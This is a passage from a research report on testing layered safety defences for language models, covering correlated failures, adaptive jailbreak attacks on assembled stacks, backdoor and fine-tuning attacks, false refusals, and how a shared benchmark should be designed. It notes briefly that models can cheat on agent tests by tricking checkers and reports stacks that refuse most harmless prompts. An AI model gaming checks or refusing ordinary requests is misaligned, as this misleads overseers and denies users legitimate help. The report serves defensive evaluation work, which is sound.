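In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defence improved on its own target but weakened the first. In 26 of the 57, the loss was less than a tenth of the earlier gain, and the team trained each sequence only once, so many of the small losses could be noise. Noise is much less likely to explain why adversarial training weakened an earlier debiasing method in all 12 sequences with that order, where the losses ranged from 19% to 72% of the reduction in bias. In the reverse order, debiasing weakened the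 adversarial training in only six of 12 sequences.

Some of these conflicts look avoidable. Meng and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the second round of training from reversing internal changes that the first defence relies on. In six conflicts they selected, the penalty removed the loss to the first defence and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's benefit. Even with such a penalty, a company should retest the earlier defences whenever it trains in a new one.

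### How often two defences fail together

Filters and guards outside the model don't change its weights, so adding one can't damage the other defences in this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the usual case for stacking defences, but how much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each of two defences, and let r be the correlation between their failures. If both defences see the same inputs, then

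share past both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example, each of two defences misses 20% of attacks, and r is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, r is 0 and 4% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If r is 0.5, 12% do (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the defences always fail together, r is 1 and the second adds nothing. At 12%, the second defence is still worth having, but three times as many attacks get through as would if the failures were independent.

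Experience with ordinary software gives little reason to expect defences to fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. The paper also cites a study of code written by 12 language models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Defences for language models often have more in common than those programmers did. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails, lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons layers fail together.

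Two defences' failures can be correlated even if the defences have nothing in common. Suppose half of all harmful requests easily get past any defence and half rarely do. Two unrelated defences each miss 40% of the easy requests and none of the hard ones, so each misses 20% overall. Both defences fail on 16% of the easy requests, which is 8% of all requests and twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. The mix of requests causes the resulting correlation of 0.25, but a tester might attribute it to a shared weakness.

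### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that "these defences fail together" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own experiment:

- The same harmful goals are reachable past each defence when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each one.
- The same prompt gets past both defences. This is the case that the formula describes.
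- An attacker who targets the assembled stack gets through.

They measured all three on a stack of seven defences around Vicuna-7B: a perplexity filter, a filter for odd tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes that read the model's internal signals, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and SmoothLLM. The attacks targeted the 100 goals in JailbreakBench. The team ran the main attack, an automated search with information about which defence it faced, three times. It succeeded on 74% of goals with no defence. The guard model cut that to 3% and SmoothLLM to 65%, while the other five defences made no measurable difference.

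When the attacker wrote separate prompts, the correlations between pairs of defences that did not include the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defences exceeded that by more than the measurement error, so these correlations are not good evidence of shared weaknesses. Controlling for how easy each goal was to achieve without a defence removed 71% of the average correlation. The experiment therefore gave no grounds for preferring one pair of defences to another.

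The second measurement can mislead even more. On 800 shared prompts, the perplexity filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Each therefore also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend scoring the undefended model on the same prompts, which shows whether a high correlation comes from a common weakness or from defences that did nothing.

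For the third measurement, the team attacked the full stack both with and without the guard, because the guard alone had stopped so many attacks that it would have hidden what the other layers contributed. The table compares the results with two predictions. The first multiplies the attacker's success rates against each layer alone, which assumes that the layers fail independently. The second counts the goals on which the attacker beat every layer in separate runs.

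| Stack | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted from separate runs | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, no guard | About 14% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven layers | About 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The six layers together did about seven points better than the best single layer. A company relying on the separate runs would have expected a gain of 17 points. The team also attacked four pairs of defences, and no pair let through fewer attacks than the stronger of its two defences did alone.

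Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between the layers, but some of it may come from randomness in the attack. If two runs against the undefended model each have a success rate of 74%, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, the formula implies that both succeed on about 67% of goals. Using those runs to predict the attack's success rate against two combined defences that did nothing would therefore give 67%, seven points below the true 74%. The gaps for the four pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points, so chance failures in the search could account for most or all of them. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the layers interfered with each other. Whatever the cause, the prediction is too optimistic about the defences, and attacking the assembled stack corrects this.

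The evidence that defences interact is much better for false refusals, where no search is involved. When the seven defences were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone. Two of the defences change the model's prompt or instructions, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

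The full stack looks like a much worse tradeoff than the guard alone. The guard let through 3.0% of attacks and led to refusals on 26% of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding six more layers changed those figures to 2.3% and 83%. The drop in successful attacks is too small to distinguish from chance, and few customers would tolerate that many refusals.

A company may still need more than a guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on individual defences with a second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. With about one-thirtieth of the first attack's budget, it did much worse than the first attack against the six other defences, but it got past the guard 19% of the time. The figures for the assembled stack come from the first attack, so they don't show whether the other layers would have caught what the guard missed, which is when a second layer would be most valuable.

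### Combinations that face only fixed attacks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reaches a much more positive conclusion about combining defences. Its best three-stage combination cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. That combination includes five guard models, whereas the disappointing six-layer stack had none. Much of the difference in results also comes from the attacks, which nobody adapted to CASCADE's combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who attacked a pipeline of safeguards directly and defeated it by breaking its stages one after another.

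Even against fixed attacks, each additional guard adds less. Checking responses with WildGuard cut attack success by 70.8%, and Llama Guard cut it by 67.0%. Together they cut it by 83.7%, compared with about 90% if they had failed independently. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and two models. Adding a third guard brought the reduction to 86.7%, and a fourth brought it to 87.6%.

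The order of the layers can also matter. CASCADE combined two changes to the prompt, a safety reminder and a set of example refusals. One order cut attack success by 30.5% and the quality of ordinary answers by 13.9%, while the other cut them by 21.9% and 9.7%. The framework chooses the best options within each stage before combining them across stages. The paper acknowledges that this could miss two defences that are mediocre alone but work well together.

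### Credit for the wrong defence

A tester may want to know which defence in a stack stopped an attack. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) investigated this for five categories from a list of risks to language-model applications published by the security organisation OWASP. The targets were four small programs that imitate a chat service. The first had no defences, and the second had only a filter for suspicious phrases. The third had only budget controls, which cap response length, restrict the choice of model and allow five requests a second from one address. The fourth had all of these defences, plus a login for the tools and a filter for private data. A scanner sent 17 kinds of probe and counted the weaknesses it found.

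| Category | No defences | Phrase filter | Budget controls | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Runaway use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Budget controls do not examine a prompt's content, yet they seem to stop every jailbreak, every leak of the system prompt and every disclosure. This is because the scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address, so the rate limit rejected many of them before they could succeed. In a second experiment with 60 attack prompts, Maiorano slowed the requests to below five a second, and the budget controls blocked none. They would therefore be no obstacle to an attacker who waited between messages. A company that later raised the limit for its best customers could also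 expose a leak that it believed another control had fixed.

The phrase filter had let no jailbreaks through, but that result was just as fragile. In the second experiment, it blocked four of 20 jailbreak prompts, and only five of 100 after a language model had reworded them.

The study is more useful as a warning about method than as a guide to defences. Most of its targets echo the prompt. It also adds the defences in groups, so it cannot show whether any two of them work better or worse together. Another target, Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone. Apart from error codes, though, the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the response contained the filter's stock phrase, so it would probably have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. The equal totals are therefore weak evidence that the model's own alignment training added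 nothing.

### Why stronger systems are harder to test

None of these experiments used a stack like the ones that protect current frontier models, and the methods work worst where defences are strongest. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna. The attack succeeded on about 15% of goals with no defence, and the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which was too unstable for comparison. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts but also refused every harmless prompt. Even the undefended model had refused half of the harmless prompts in one collection. The comparison without the guard still held. Six layers together let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the 1.3% predicted from separate runs and the 5.3% let through by the best single layer.

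Correlated failure probably matters more for strong defences than for weak ones. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss about one attack in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. A test of 3,000 attempts could distinguish these cases, because a tester would expect about 15 attacks to get past both layers if failures were correlated and usually none if they were independent.

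Getting access is harder. To estimate the correlation, a tester has to record each layer's result on the same attacks, but outsiders who use a commercial model see only the final response. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also notes that a provider may add stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, so the stack can change during the test. It suggests that researchers use providers' testing programmes, if these let them control the internal safety settings.

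Defence stacks for agents often combine a language model that reviews each action with fixed rules about what the agent may do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether these two kinds of check fail independently. It notes that an earlier version of the seven-layer study did not cover agents and included only one language-model judge and no hand-written rules.

There is also little evidence on combinations of defences that span a model's whole life. CASCADE leaves out training-stage defences, and Meng and colleagues leave out filters. The main example of defences from two stages being tested together is O'Brien and colleagues' pairing of data filtering with circuit breaking. For now, the company that develops a model is better placed than any outsider to test the full combination, because it can switch off one defence at a time and attack those that remain.

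## What a shared benchmark would have to specify

Two tests with the same attack, model and defences can produce different rankings because their designers chose different budgets, judges and settings. A shared benchmark would have to settle those choices in advance. It should leave others open, since a data filter and a guard model need different tests, and testers must be free to try new attacks. The table shows one workable way to divide what the benchmark fixes from what it leaves open.

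| Part of the test | Fixed for everyone | Free to vary | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | A few open models with published training data | Extra models, including closed ones | Attack success and utility without the defence |
| Threat models | The attacker's goal, access and knowledge at each stage | Additional attackers | Results for every attacker, including those the developer did not plan for |
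| Attacks | A repeatable set for each attacker, partly secret | Adaptive attacks by outside testers | Fixed and adaptive results separately |
| Attack budgets | Several spending levels for each attacker | How the attacker spends the budget | Success at every level, with the cost in dollars |
| Tuning | The same number of trial runs and the same computing limit for every defence and attack | The settings tried | Results with default and tuned settings |
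| Judges | Written criteria and one main judge for each kind of harm | Extra judges | The judge's error rates on each defence, checked against human labels |
| Utility and cost | The tests, the false-alarm rates and the minimum utility | Other operating points | Lost capability, false refusals, delay and money, each on its own |
| Cross-stage tests | Attacks from every stage that could reach the defence | Further pairings | A result, or a statement that the attack cannot apply |
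| Assembled stack | Which combinations to run | The defences and their order | Attack success and false refusals for each combination |
| Repeated runs | A minimum number for each source of randomness | Extra runs | Every run, with a margin of error |

The rows on judges, adaptive attacks and utility follow from results already described. The others raise problems of their own.

### Starting models and undefended scores

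A low attack success rate does not show that a defence works if the attack barely worked on the undefended model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues attacked three small models with BadEdit, which plants a trigger by editing the weights directly, on two classification tasks each. BadEdit's original paper had reported near-perfect success on GPT-2, an older model. In their tests, with no defence, the attack succeeded 40% of the time on one combination of model and task, 21% and 11% on two others, and less than 2% on the remaining three. On two of those three, the success rate was zero both before and after hardening with the defence RepNoise.

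A benchmark could require an attack to succeed at least half the time on the undefended model before a defence's result against it counts. None of the six combinations would qualify. The rule would also exclude the best-protected commercial models, but testing a defence on a model that already resists every available attack shows very little about the defence.

Testers need the undefended utility score for the same reason. Another defence, Vaccine, cut BadEdit's success rate from 40% to 9.5% on a news-sorting task, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 32% to 13%. Random guessing among the four categories would score 25%.

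The most developed baseline so far belongs to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons judges responses with and without a jailbreak by a standard that it already maintains for a separate safety benchmark, so testers can't pick a definition of harm that suits the attack study. The main result is

resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

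Across eight open-weight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap is a poor score on its own. If one system's unsafe responses rise from 2% to 12% and another's from 30% to 35%, the second has the smaller gap but is much less safe. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, so their gaps were negative. MLCommons suggests several possible reasons, including that a system may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak or fail to understand the disguised request.

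A benchmark for defences also has to test each model with and without the defence, both before and under attack, which gives four rates per model. The benefit of the defence is the difference between the two rates under attack.

Pre-training defences need a different starting point, because the developer has to train a filtered model from scratch. The benchmark would fix the corpus, network design and amount of training, and supply an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one of their runs takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations a second and $3 an hour for the chip, a run would cost roughly $47,000. Three filtered and three unfiltered runs would cost about $285,000, more than most university groups can afford. The organisers should therefore train the unfiltered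 models once and publish them. After alignment training, the same models could serve as the starting point for fine-tuning and deployment tests, so that results from different stages would share a baseline.

### Attackers and tuning

A shared benchmark should define its threat models by what the attacker can access. Batzolis and colleagues found that existing frameworks divide the stages by engineering workflow or regulation, and that neither matches the boundaries that matter for security. Covering the four stages requires at least six types of attacker, because fine-tuning and deployment each need two. Fine-tuning tests must include customers who upload data and people who download the weights, while deployment tests must include users who type prompts and outsiders who hide instructions in what the model reads.

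The threat model should also specify what the defender knows. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, distinguishes defenders who know all of the test's attacks in advance from those who know only some or none. None of the 16 classifiers it ranked had been trained on every attack in the test, and the leading ones had been trained on less than 12% of them. A benchmark for language models could create the same conditions by publishing some attacks for developers to tune against and keeping others secret. If a defence does much better on the published attacks, its developer has probably fitted it to them.

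Equal tuning is hard to arrange. Li and colleagues standardised the software and scoring but kept the settings from each method's original paper. They argue that the remaining differences come from the methods themselves, but this is only partly true, because the original settings suited other models. *TamperBench* showed that fixed settings can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is.

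Alternatively, a benchmark could give every defence and every attack the same number of trial runs, say 40. This would still favour some methods, because 40 runs are enough to explore two settings thoroughly but far too few to explore ten. A single run may also take minutes for one method and days for another. Publishing a limit on total computing alongside the number of runs would at least let readers see which methods had the advantage. Testers should also freeze the defence before they tune the attack, because a real attacker can study a finished product.

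### Stacks and repeated runs

Maiorano notes that measuring every interaction among k defences requires testing all 2^k combinations. Seven defences make 128 combinations, and each needs its own adaptive attack. A smaller design tests the undefended model, each defence alone, the full stack, and the full stack with one defence missing at a time. That takes 2k + 2 combinations, or 16 for seven defences. It would miss some interactions between particular pairs, but it measures how much each defence adds to the others, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for one more layer.

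Repeated runs help only if something that affects the result can vary between them. Maiorano ran each configuration ten times and got identical counts every time, because the targets were simple programs with no randomness. The resulting margins of error were zero, even though a different set of prompts could have given different results. Testers have to repeat the training when a defence is trained into the weights, and repeat the search when an attack is automated.

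Reusing the same requests can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a tester turns 24 harmful requests into 240 attack prompts, ten for each, and 20% succeed. If the 240 outcomes were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If all ten versions of a request succeeded or failed together, the test would in effect have only 24 cases, and the margin would be about 16 points. MLCommons used 24 requests for each category of harm and transformed them repeatedly. Partly for this reason, it has not published each system's results by category, but says it will once it can give proper margins of error.

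### What the published proposals leave out

*Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), offers the proposal closest to a full specification. (TeleAI-Safety is by a different team.) The survey calls for four components: a standard suite of threat models, a scoring protocol that covers security, utility and efficiency, a set of reference models, and an automated open-source pipeline.

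These would solve many of the problems with existing comparisons, but the short outline leaves the hardest choices open, with no attack budgets, tuning rules, checks on judges or minimum number of runs. Chen and colleagues do warn elsewhere in the survey against comparing security scores from studies with different threat models, budgets or evaluation protocols. Their list of threats includes adaptive and multi-stage attacks, but also hallucination and bias, which often occur without an attacker. It omits someone downloading a model and retraining it, probably because the survey concentrates on threats that involve data.

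Chen and colleagues want the reference models to range from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and to include GPT and Claude. Outsiders cannot filter the training data of those two families or alter their weights, so most of the defences in the first three stages cannot run on them. Their providers also replace them often. Closed models are useful for testing whole deployed systems, but the shared baseline has to use open models.

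A fully open pipeline lets anyone check the results, but developers can also train on the test. MLCommons publishes its methods, its classification of attacks and its judge's error rates, but shows the attack prompts only to authorised reviewers. For attacks, this is better than full openness, provided the reviewers are independent of the developers.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give a checklist of ten things that every study should report, including the boundary of the system under test, what the attacker can reach, what the defence protects, what counts as success, and where the defence is placed. They want tests to include retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memory and long conversations, along with harmless requests that look suspicious. For closed models, they recommend repeating the evaluation over time, because the provider may change the model without notice.

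Such a checklist would prevent many misreadings, but two studies could both complete it and still not be comparable, because it standardises only the reporting, not the experiments. It has no item for the undefended score, the amount of tuning or the judge's accuracy. On budgets, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask only whether an attack needs many queries. They also call for research on combinations of defences and suggest what to test, such as whether an agent is limited to the tools it has permission to use, but they don't design the experiment.

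*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is the only one of the three that its designers have built and run, and it is correspondingly narrow. It covers single text prompts, not long conversations, agents, poisoned training data or changes to the weights. Testers can run it on a model with or without its guards, so it could measure some stacks. Its judge still makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable. Since a large consortium has not yet met its own standard for one stage, the other three would probably need a lot of work.

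### One score or a profile

Someone has to decide whether to combine a benchmark's results for several threats. The table gives invented attack success rates for two defences, so lower is better. The weights are for jailbreaks, fine-tuning and backdoors, in that order.

| | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.10 | 0.45 | A |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.50 | B |
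| Backdoors | 0.20 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | A |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 0.50 | B |
| Closed service (weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.19 | 0.46 | A |
| Open-weight release (weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.495 | B |

A company that keeps its model weights private should probably choose A, and one that releases them should choose B. Ranking by the mean puts A first for both companies, and ranking by the worst case puts B first for both, so each ranking is wrong for one of them. If jailbreaks and backdoors are weighted equally, A has the better weighted average until fine-tuning gets about 45% of the total weight.

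A weighted average has a clear meaning if the weights match the share of each kind of attack the company will face and every successful attack does the same harm. Neither condition is likely to hold. Attackers who read that A fails against fine-tuning will try fine-tuning more often, which changes the weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also point out that a jailbreak of an isolated chatbot may matter less than a prompt injection that succeeds less often but reaches an agent with access to private documents and email.

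Scoring by the worst case doesn't require weighting the attacks, and it is appropriate when an attacker can choose any method. But it includes threats that a particular company may not face, and it depends on how large a budget the benchmark gives each attacker. With fewer training steps, A's 0.90 might have been 0.40, and A would then have won on the worst case too.

Real defences also rank differently on average and worst-case performance. Dai and colleagues rank them separately on each, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths. They score each classifier's accuracy against an attack on a scale where 100 is the accuracy of a classifier trained specifically to resist that attack. The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The top three defences on the worst case came fourth, fifth and sixth on average.

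Their scale allows for some attacks being harder to resist than others, which seems fairer than a plain mean, but it can also change which defence ranks first. In the invented example, each defence's score for a threat becomes the share of attacks it resists, as a percentage of the better of the two shares. A then scores 100, 20 and 100, with a mean of 73.3. B scores 61.1, 100 and 62.5, with a mean of 74.5, so B now leads on the same results.

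Ranking by majority vote avoids the question of scale, because it counts only which defence wins on each threat. A beats B on two threats out of three. But suppose a third, invented defence, C, has success rates of 0.60 for jailbreaks, 0.70 for fine-tuning and 0.10 for backdoors. B beats C on two threats, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. Averaging the ranks doesn't produce one either. Without C, A has an average rank of 1.33 and B has 1.67, but with C included, all three average 2.

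Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in published language model results on 57 subjects of a general knowledge test. When they searched sets of three measures of accuracy and efficiency, they found circles on 51 subjects. On 44, adding one model reversed the average-rank order of two others. They also prove that majority voting works well under certain conditions, one of which is that the models can be arranged in a line so that every measure has a single peak and falls away on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tried. No such line exists for A, B and C, because each comes last on one threat, and the one in the middle could never come last. Benchmark organisers could check whether such a line exists before publishing any overall ranking.

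Some ways of combining scores are also easier to cheat than others. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the typical model needed training on 13 when models were ranked by mean score, but 22 when they were ranked by the average share of rivals beaten on each task. However, the second ranking can change when a new competitor enters, because it gives the same order as averaging ranks when there are no ties.

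A benchmark for defences would have far fewer than 24 threats, which makes cheating easier. If B's developer trained on the published jailbreak prompts and lowered B's rate on them from 0.45 to 0.15, B's mean would fall to 0.38 and B would overtake A, despite being no better against fine-tuning, backdoors or any new jailbreak.

A single score for the whole lifecycle would combine results for attackers with different kinds of access, and weighting those results would mean assuming how a company intends to release its model. The benchmark's organisers cannot decide that for everyone. The best argument for a single score is that readers will make one anyway, since few officials or customers will study a page of separate rates and a developer will advertise whichever looks best. A single number can also be easy to understand. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI gives each model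 a price to break, and anyone can understand the difference between $58 and more than $14,000, but those prices cover only attackers who send prompts.

The official result should therefore be a profile of scores, one for each threat, each with its own pass mark. Dai and colleagues include this option in their framework, as a separate limit on the error rate for each attack. With pass marks of 0.25 for jailbreaks, 0.60 for fine-tuning and 0.25 for backdoors, A fails once and B fails twice, so neither is good enough, which the averages do not show. Setting pass marks also takes judgement, but readers can see which one a defence missed and by how much.

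Organisers could then add weighted scores for a few common situations, such as a closed chat service or an open-weight release, and state the weights at which the ranking of defences changes. This would give a company a ranking suited to its plans. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) provides something similar for general benchmarks, with eight ways of combining rankings that can take account of the user's preferences.

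### One benchmark or several linked ones

A single lifecycle benchmark would have one set of models, one group of organisers and one schedule. Its main advantage is that somebody would be responsible for tests that involve more than one stage. Specialists in jailbreaks have little reason to check whether a fine-tuning defence still works after someone plants a backdoor, and nobody can work out how well defences work together from separate tests of each one.

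The main objection to a shared benchmark is that its parts would go out of date at different speeds. New jailbreaks appear constantly, while a pre-training test may take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to repeat. If the organisers update only the jailbreaks, this year's overall results can't be compared with last year's. If they wait to update every part together, the deployment results will describe attacks that no one uses any more. Using one threat list and one judge throughout would also mean that a mistake in either affects the results at every stage.

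Linked benchmarks would leave each stage to the people who know it best. TamperBench already covers attacks on the weights, AgentDojo covers agents, and MLCommons covers single-prompt jailbreaks. BackdoorLLM covers backdoors, with eight attack strategies on six model architectures, according to Chen and colleagues. Each benchmark could change at its own pace, and a common reporting format would let readers combine the results.

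Such a format is feasible, because one exists for AI evaluations in general. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes this format, which was developed with feedback from about 150 researchers and other specialists. Each record shows who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, their settings, and whether a higher score is better. It can also include every response. By May 2026, the collection held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats.

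The best objection to linking is that a common format records differences without removing them, as the same project shows. Testers had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test because they used different evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues keep both scores as valid records and show why they differ. That is the right policy for an archive, but a company choosing a defence would still not know which score to use.

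They also accept incomplete records so that older results can be included. A collection of defence results would have to be stricter, because a record with no attack budget or undefended score is nearly useless for comparison, and papers omit these details most often. At a minimum, each record should contain the attacker's access and budget, the undefended score, the judge's error rates and the amount of tuning. Older studies could go into a separate section excluded from rankings.

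Linked benchmarks are the better choice if they share not only a format but also the same open starting models and, wherever they test for the same harm, the same judge. Developers would submit each defence once, as a set of weights or a working filter, and every benchmark whose attacks apply to it would test that copy. A model hardened against fine-tuning would then also be tested against jailbreaks and backdoors, even if its developer might have preferred to skip those tests. Most cross-stage tests would become routine, but the assembled stack would still need a separate joint test, which could run once a year on the few combinations that companies are most likely to use.

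## Why agreement is hard, and who could set a standard

A set of linked benchmarks would need money, access to companies' models, and organisers that both the companies and their critics trust. Some of the obstacles are smaller than they look, but others have no good solution yet.

### Paying for the runs

A test of ten defences against ten attacks on five models, with 40 trials of each combination to find good attack settings, takes

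10 × 10 × 5 × 40 = 20,000 runs

This is affordable for short fine-tuning attacks, and TamperBench has already run several thousand such trials. If a run takes an hour on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, 20,000 runs cost $60,000. Longer attacks and larger models cost more. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on models with 6.9 billion parameters would take about nine hours on the same chip, so 20,000 runs would cost about $525,000. On models ten times as large, they would cost more than $5 million.

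Organisers could avoid much of this expense by first giving every combination eight trials, which takes 4,000 runs, and then continuing with only the three most harmful attacks on each of the 50 defended models. Another 32 trials of each would take 50 × 3 × 32 = 4,800 runs, for a total of 8,800. However, they might drop an attack too early if it works only with unusual settings.

Human labels may cost more than computing. To check the judge on 200 responses from each of the 50 defended models, people would have to label 10,000 responses. If a weapons expert spends five minutes on each and charges $100 an hour, the labels would cost about $83,000.

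Data filtering is much more expensive to test. Testing ten filters on five models the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would take 50 training runs from scratch. At roughly $47,000 each, the runs would cost about $2.4 million, excluding the cost of attacking the models.

Smaller proxy models would cut the cost sharply, since training a model with 1 billion parameters on the same text costs about a seventh as much. But results from small models can be misleading. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method became much more durable with scale, and the backdoor that spread between languages did so only in larger models. Small models are good for debugging the software and narrowing the search for attack settings. To save money on the ranking, organisers would do better to test fewer defences on models of a realistic size.

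### Closed models and dangerous test material

Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, and they may not be able to test the same one twice. Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case. In June 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off all public access. After restoring access, Anthropic explained that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately blocked more harmless but borderline requests than those on earlier models, and that they might change over time. It later rewrote the rules for the biology classifier. An undated test result for "Claude Fable 5" could therefore refer to any of several defence stacks.

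*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MLCommons' first jailbreak benchmark, lists what an auditor would need, including the judge's settings and a log of every prompt and response. Each log entry would have the time, the model version and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that reveals later changes to the data. The paper also recommends a new test whenever the model changes. The log would show what the testers saw, but nobody could repeat the test after the provider withdrew that version unless the provider kept a frozen copy for testers.

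Secure testing on the developer's premises would solve more of the problem, because outside testers could fine-tune a copy of the model or switch off one layer of the stack at a time without the weights leaving the building. But the developer would control the machines and could record the testers' secret attacks, so the testers would have to treat each set of attacks as public after one round. The developer could also refuse entry to a tester who had published a bad result, unless a law or contract guaranteed access.

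Test material about weapons is dangerous in itself. Scale AI limited *Fortress* to unclassified information, so its prompts cannot cover what only governments know. Powerful jailbreaks are also unsafe to publish. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write in AI Frontiers that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in July 2026, the month before their article appeared.

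Reporting a jailbreak to a company protects the public but makes later comparisons using that jailbreak unfair, because the company patches the flaw while a rival that never heard of it remains vulnerable and looks worse. Organisers could reduce this unfairness by running a new attack on every company's model in the same week and then sending the successful prompts to all the companies.

### Tests that wear out

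Developers can train on any test they have seen. MLCommons therefore gives developers a practice set for AILuminate, its ordinary safety benchmark, and withholds the official set. But Goel and colleagues took the prompts for the first jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so developers who had trained on that set could have improved their scores without making their models safer in general.

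Keeping test prompts secret works best for models with downloadable weights, which testers can run on their own machines. To test a closed model, they usually have to send the prompts to the provider's servers. The provider could promise not to keep them, but outsiders would have trouble checking. Organisers can limit the damage from any leak by retiring part of the secret set after each round.

Models can also cheat without help from their developers. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers ways models cheat on tests of agents, and software that reads transcripts to catch them. Cheating could distort a defence's utility score, because an agent that tricks the program checking its work looks as useful as one that did the task.

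Even an uncontaminated test goes out of date as attackers find new methods. Scale AI ranked models on the 1,000 human-written prompts in *Adversarial Robustness* until it retired the ranking in January 2025, and it released *Fortress* that June. Comparing one model's score on the first test with another's on the second would not show whether defences had improved.

Versioned releases make such breaks visible, and organisers can sometimes compare results across a break by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Price statisticians do the same when they change the basket of goods. Suppose three defences let through 5%, 10% and 20% of the old attacks, and 10%, 20% and 40% of the new ones. The rate doubles for all three, so organisers could roughly convert old scores to new ones. If the new rates were instead 40%, 10% and 20%, no conversion would work, and the organisers would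 have to start a new series.

### What counts as harm

Companies disagree about which responses a defence should prevent. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should always block the most dangerous group, which includes ransomware and other malware. They also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as authorised penetration tests, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. They should allow many lower-risk requests and all ordinary defensive work.

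The boundary between the two middle groups depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block searches for software flaws only when other widely available models cannot find those flaws. The same request could therefore change from high-risk to low-risk when a rival releases a better model. A benchmark with a fixed list of forbidden requests would then penalise a classifier for allowing that request, as its developer intended.

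A benchmark can avoid the disagreement by testing only harms on which almost everyone agrees. Scale AI did this for its older ranking, while acknowledging that companies are likely to define harm differently. However, such a test leaves out borderline requests, where a company most needs to know how two defences differ. Scale AI based the prompts in *Fortress* on US and international law, which gives the choice of prompts an outside authority. But laws differ between countries and do not settle how much technical detail a response may safely include.

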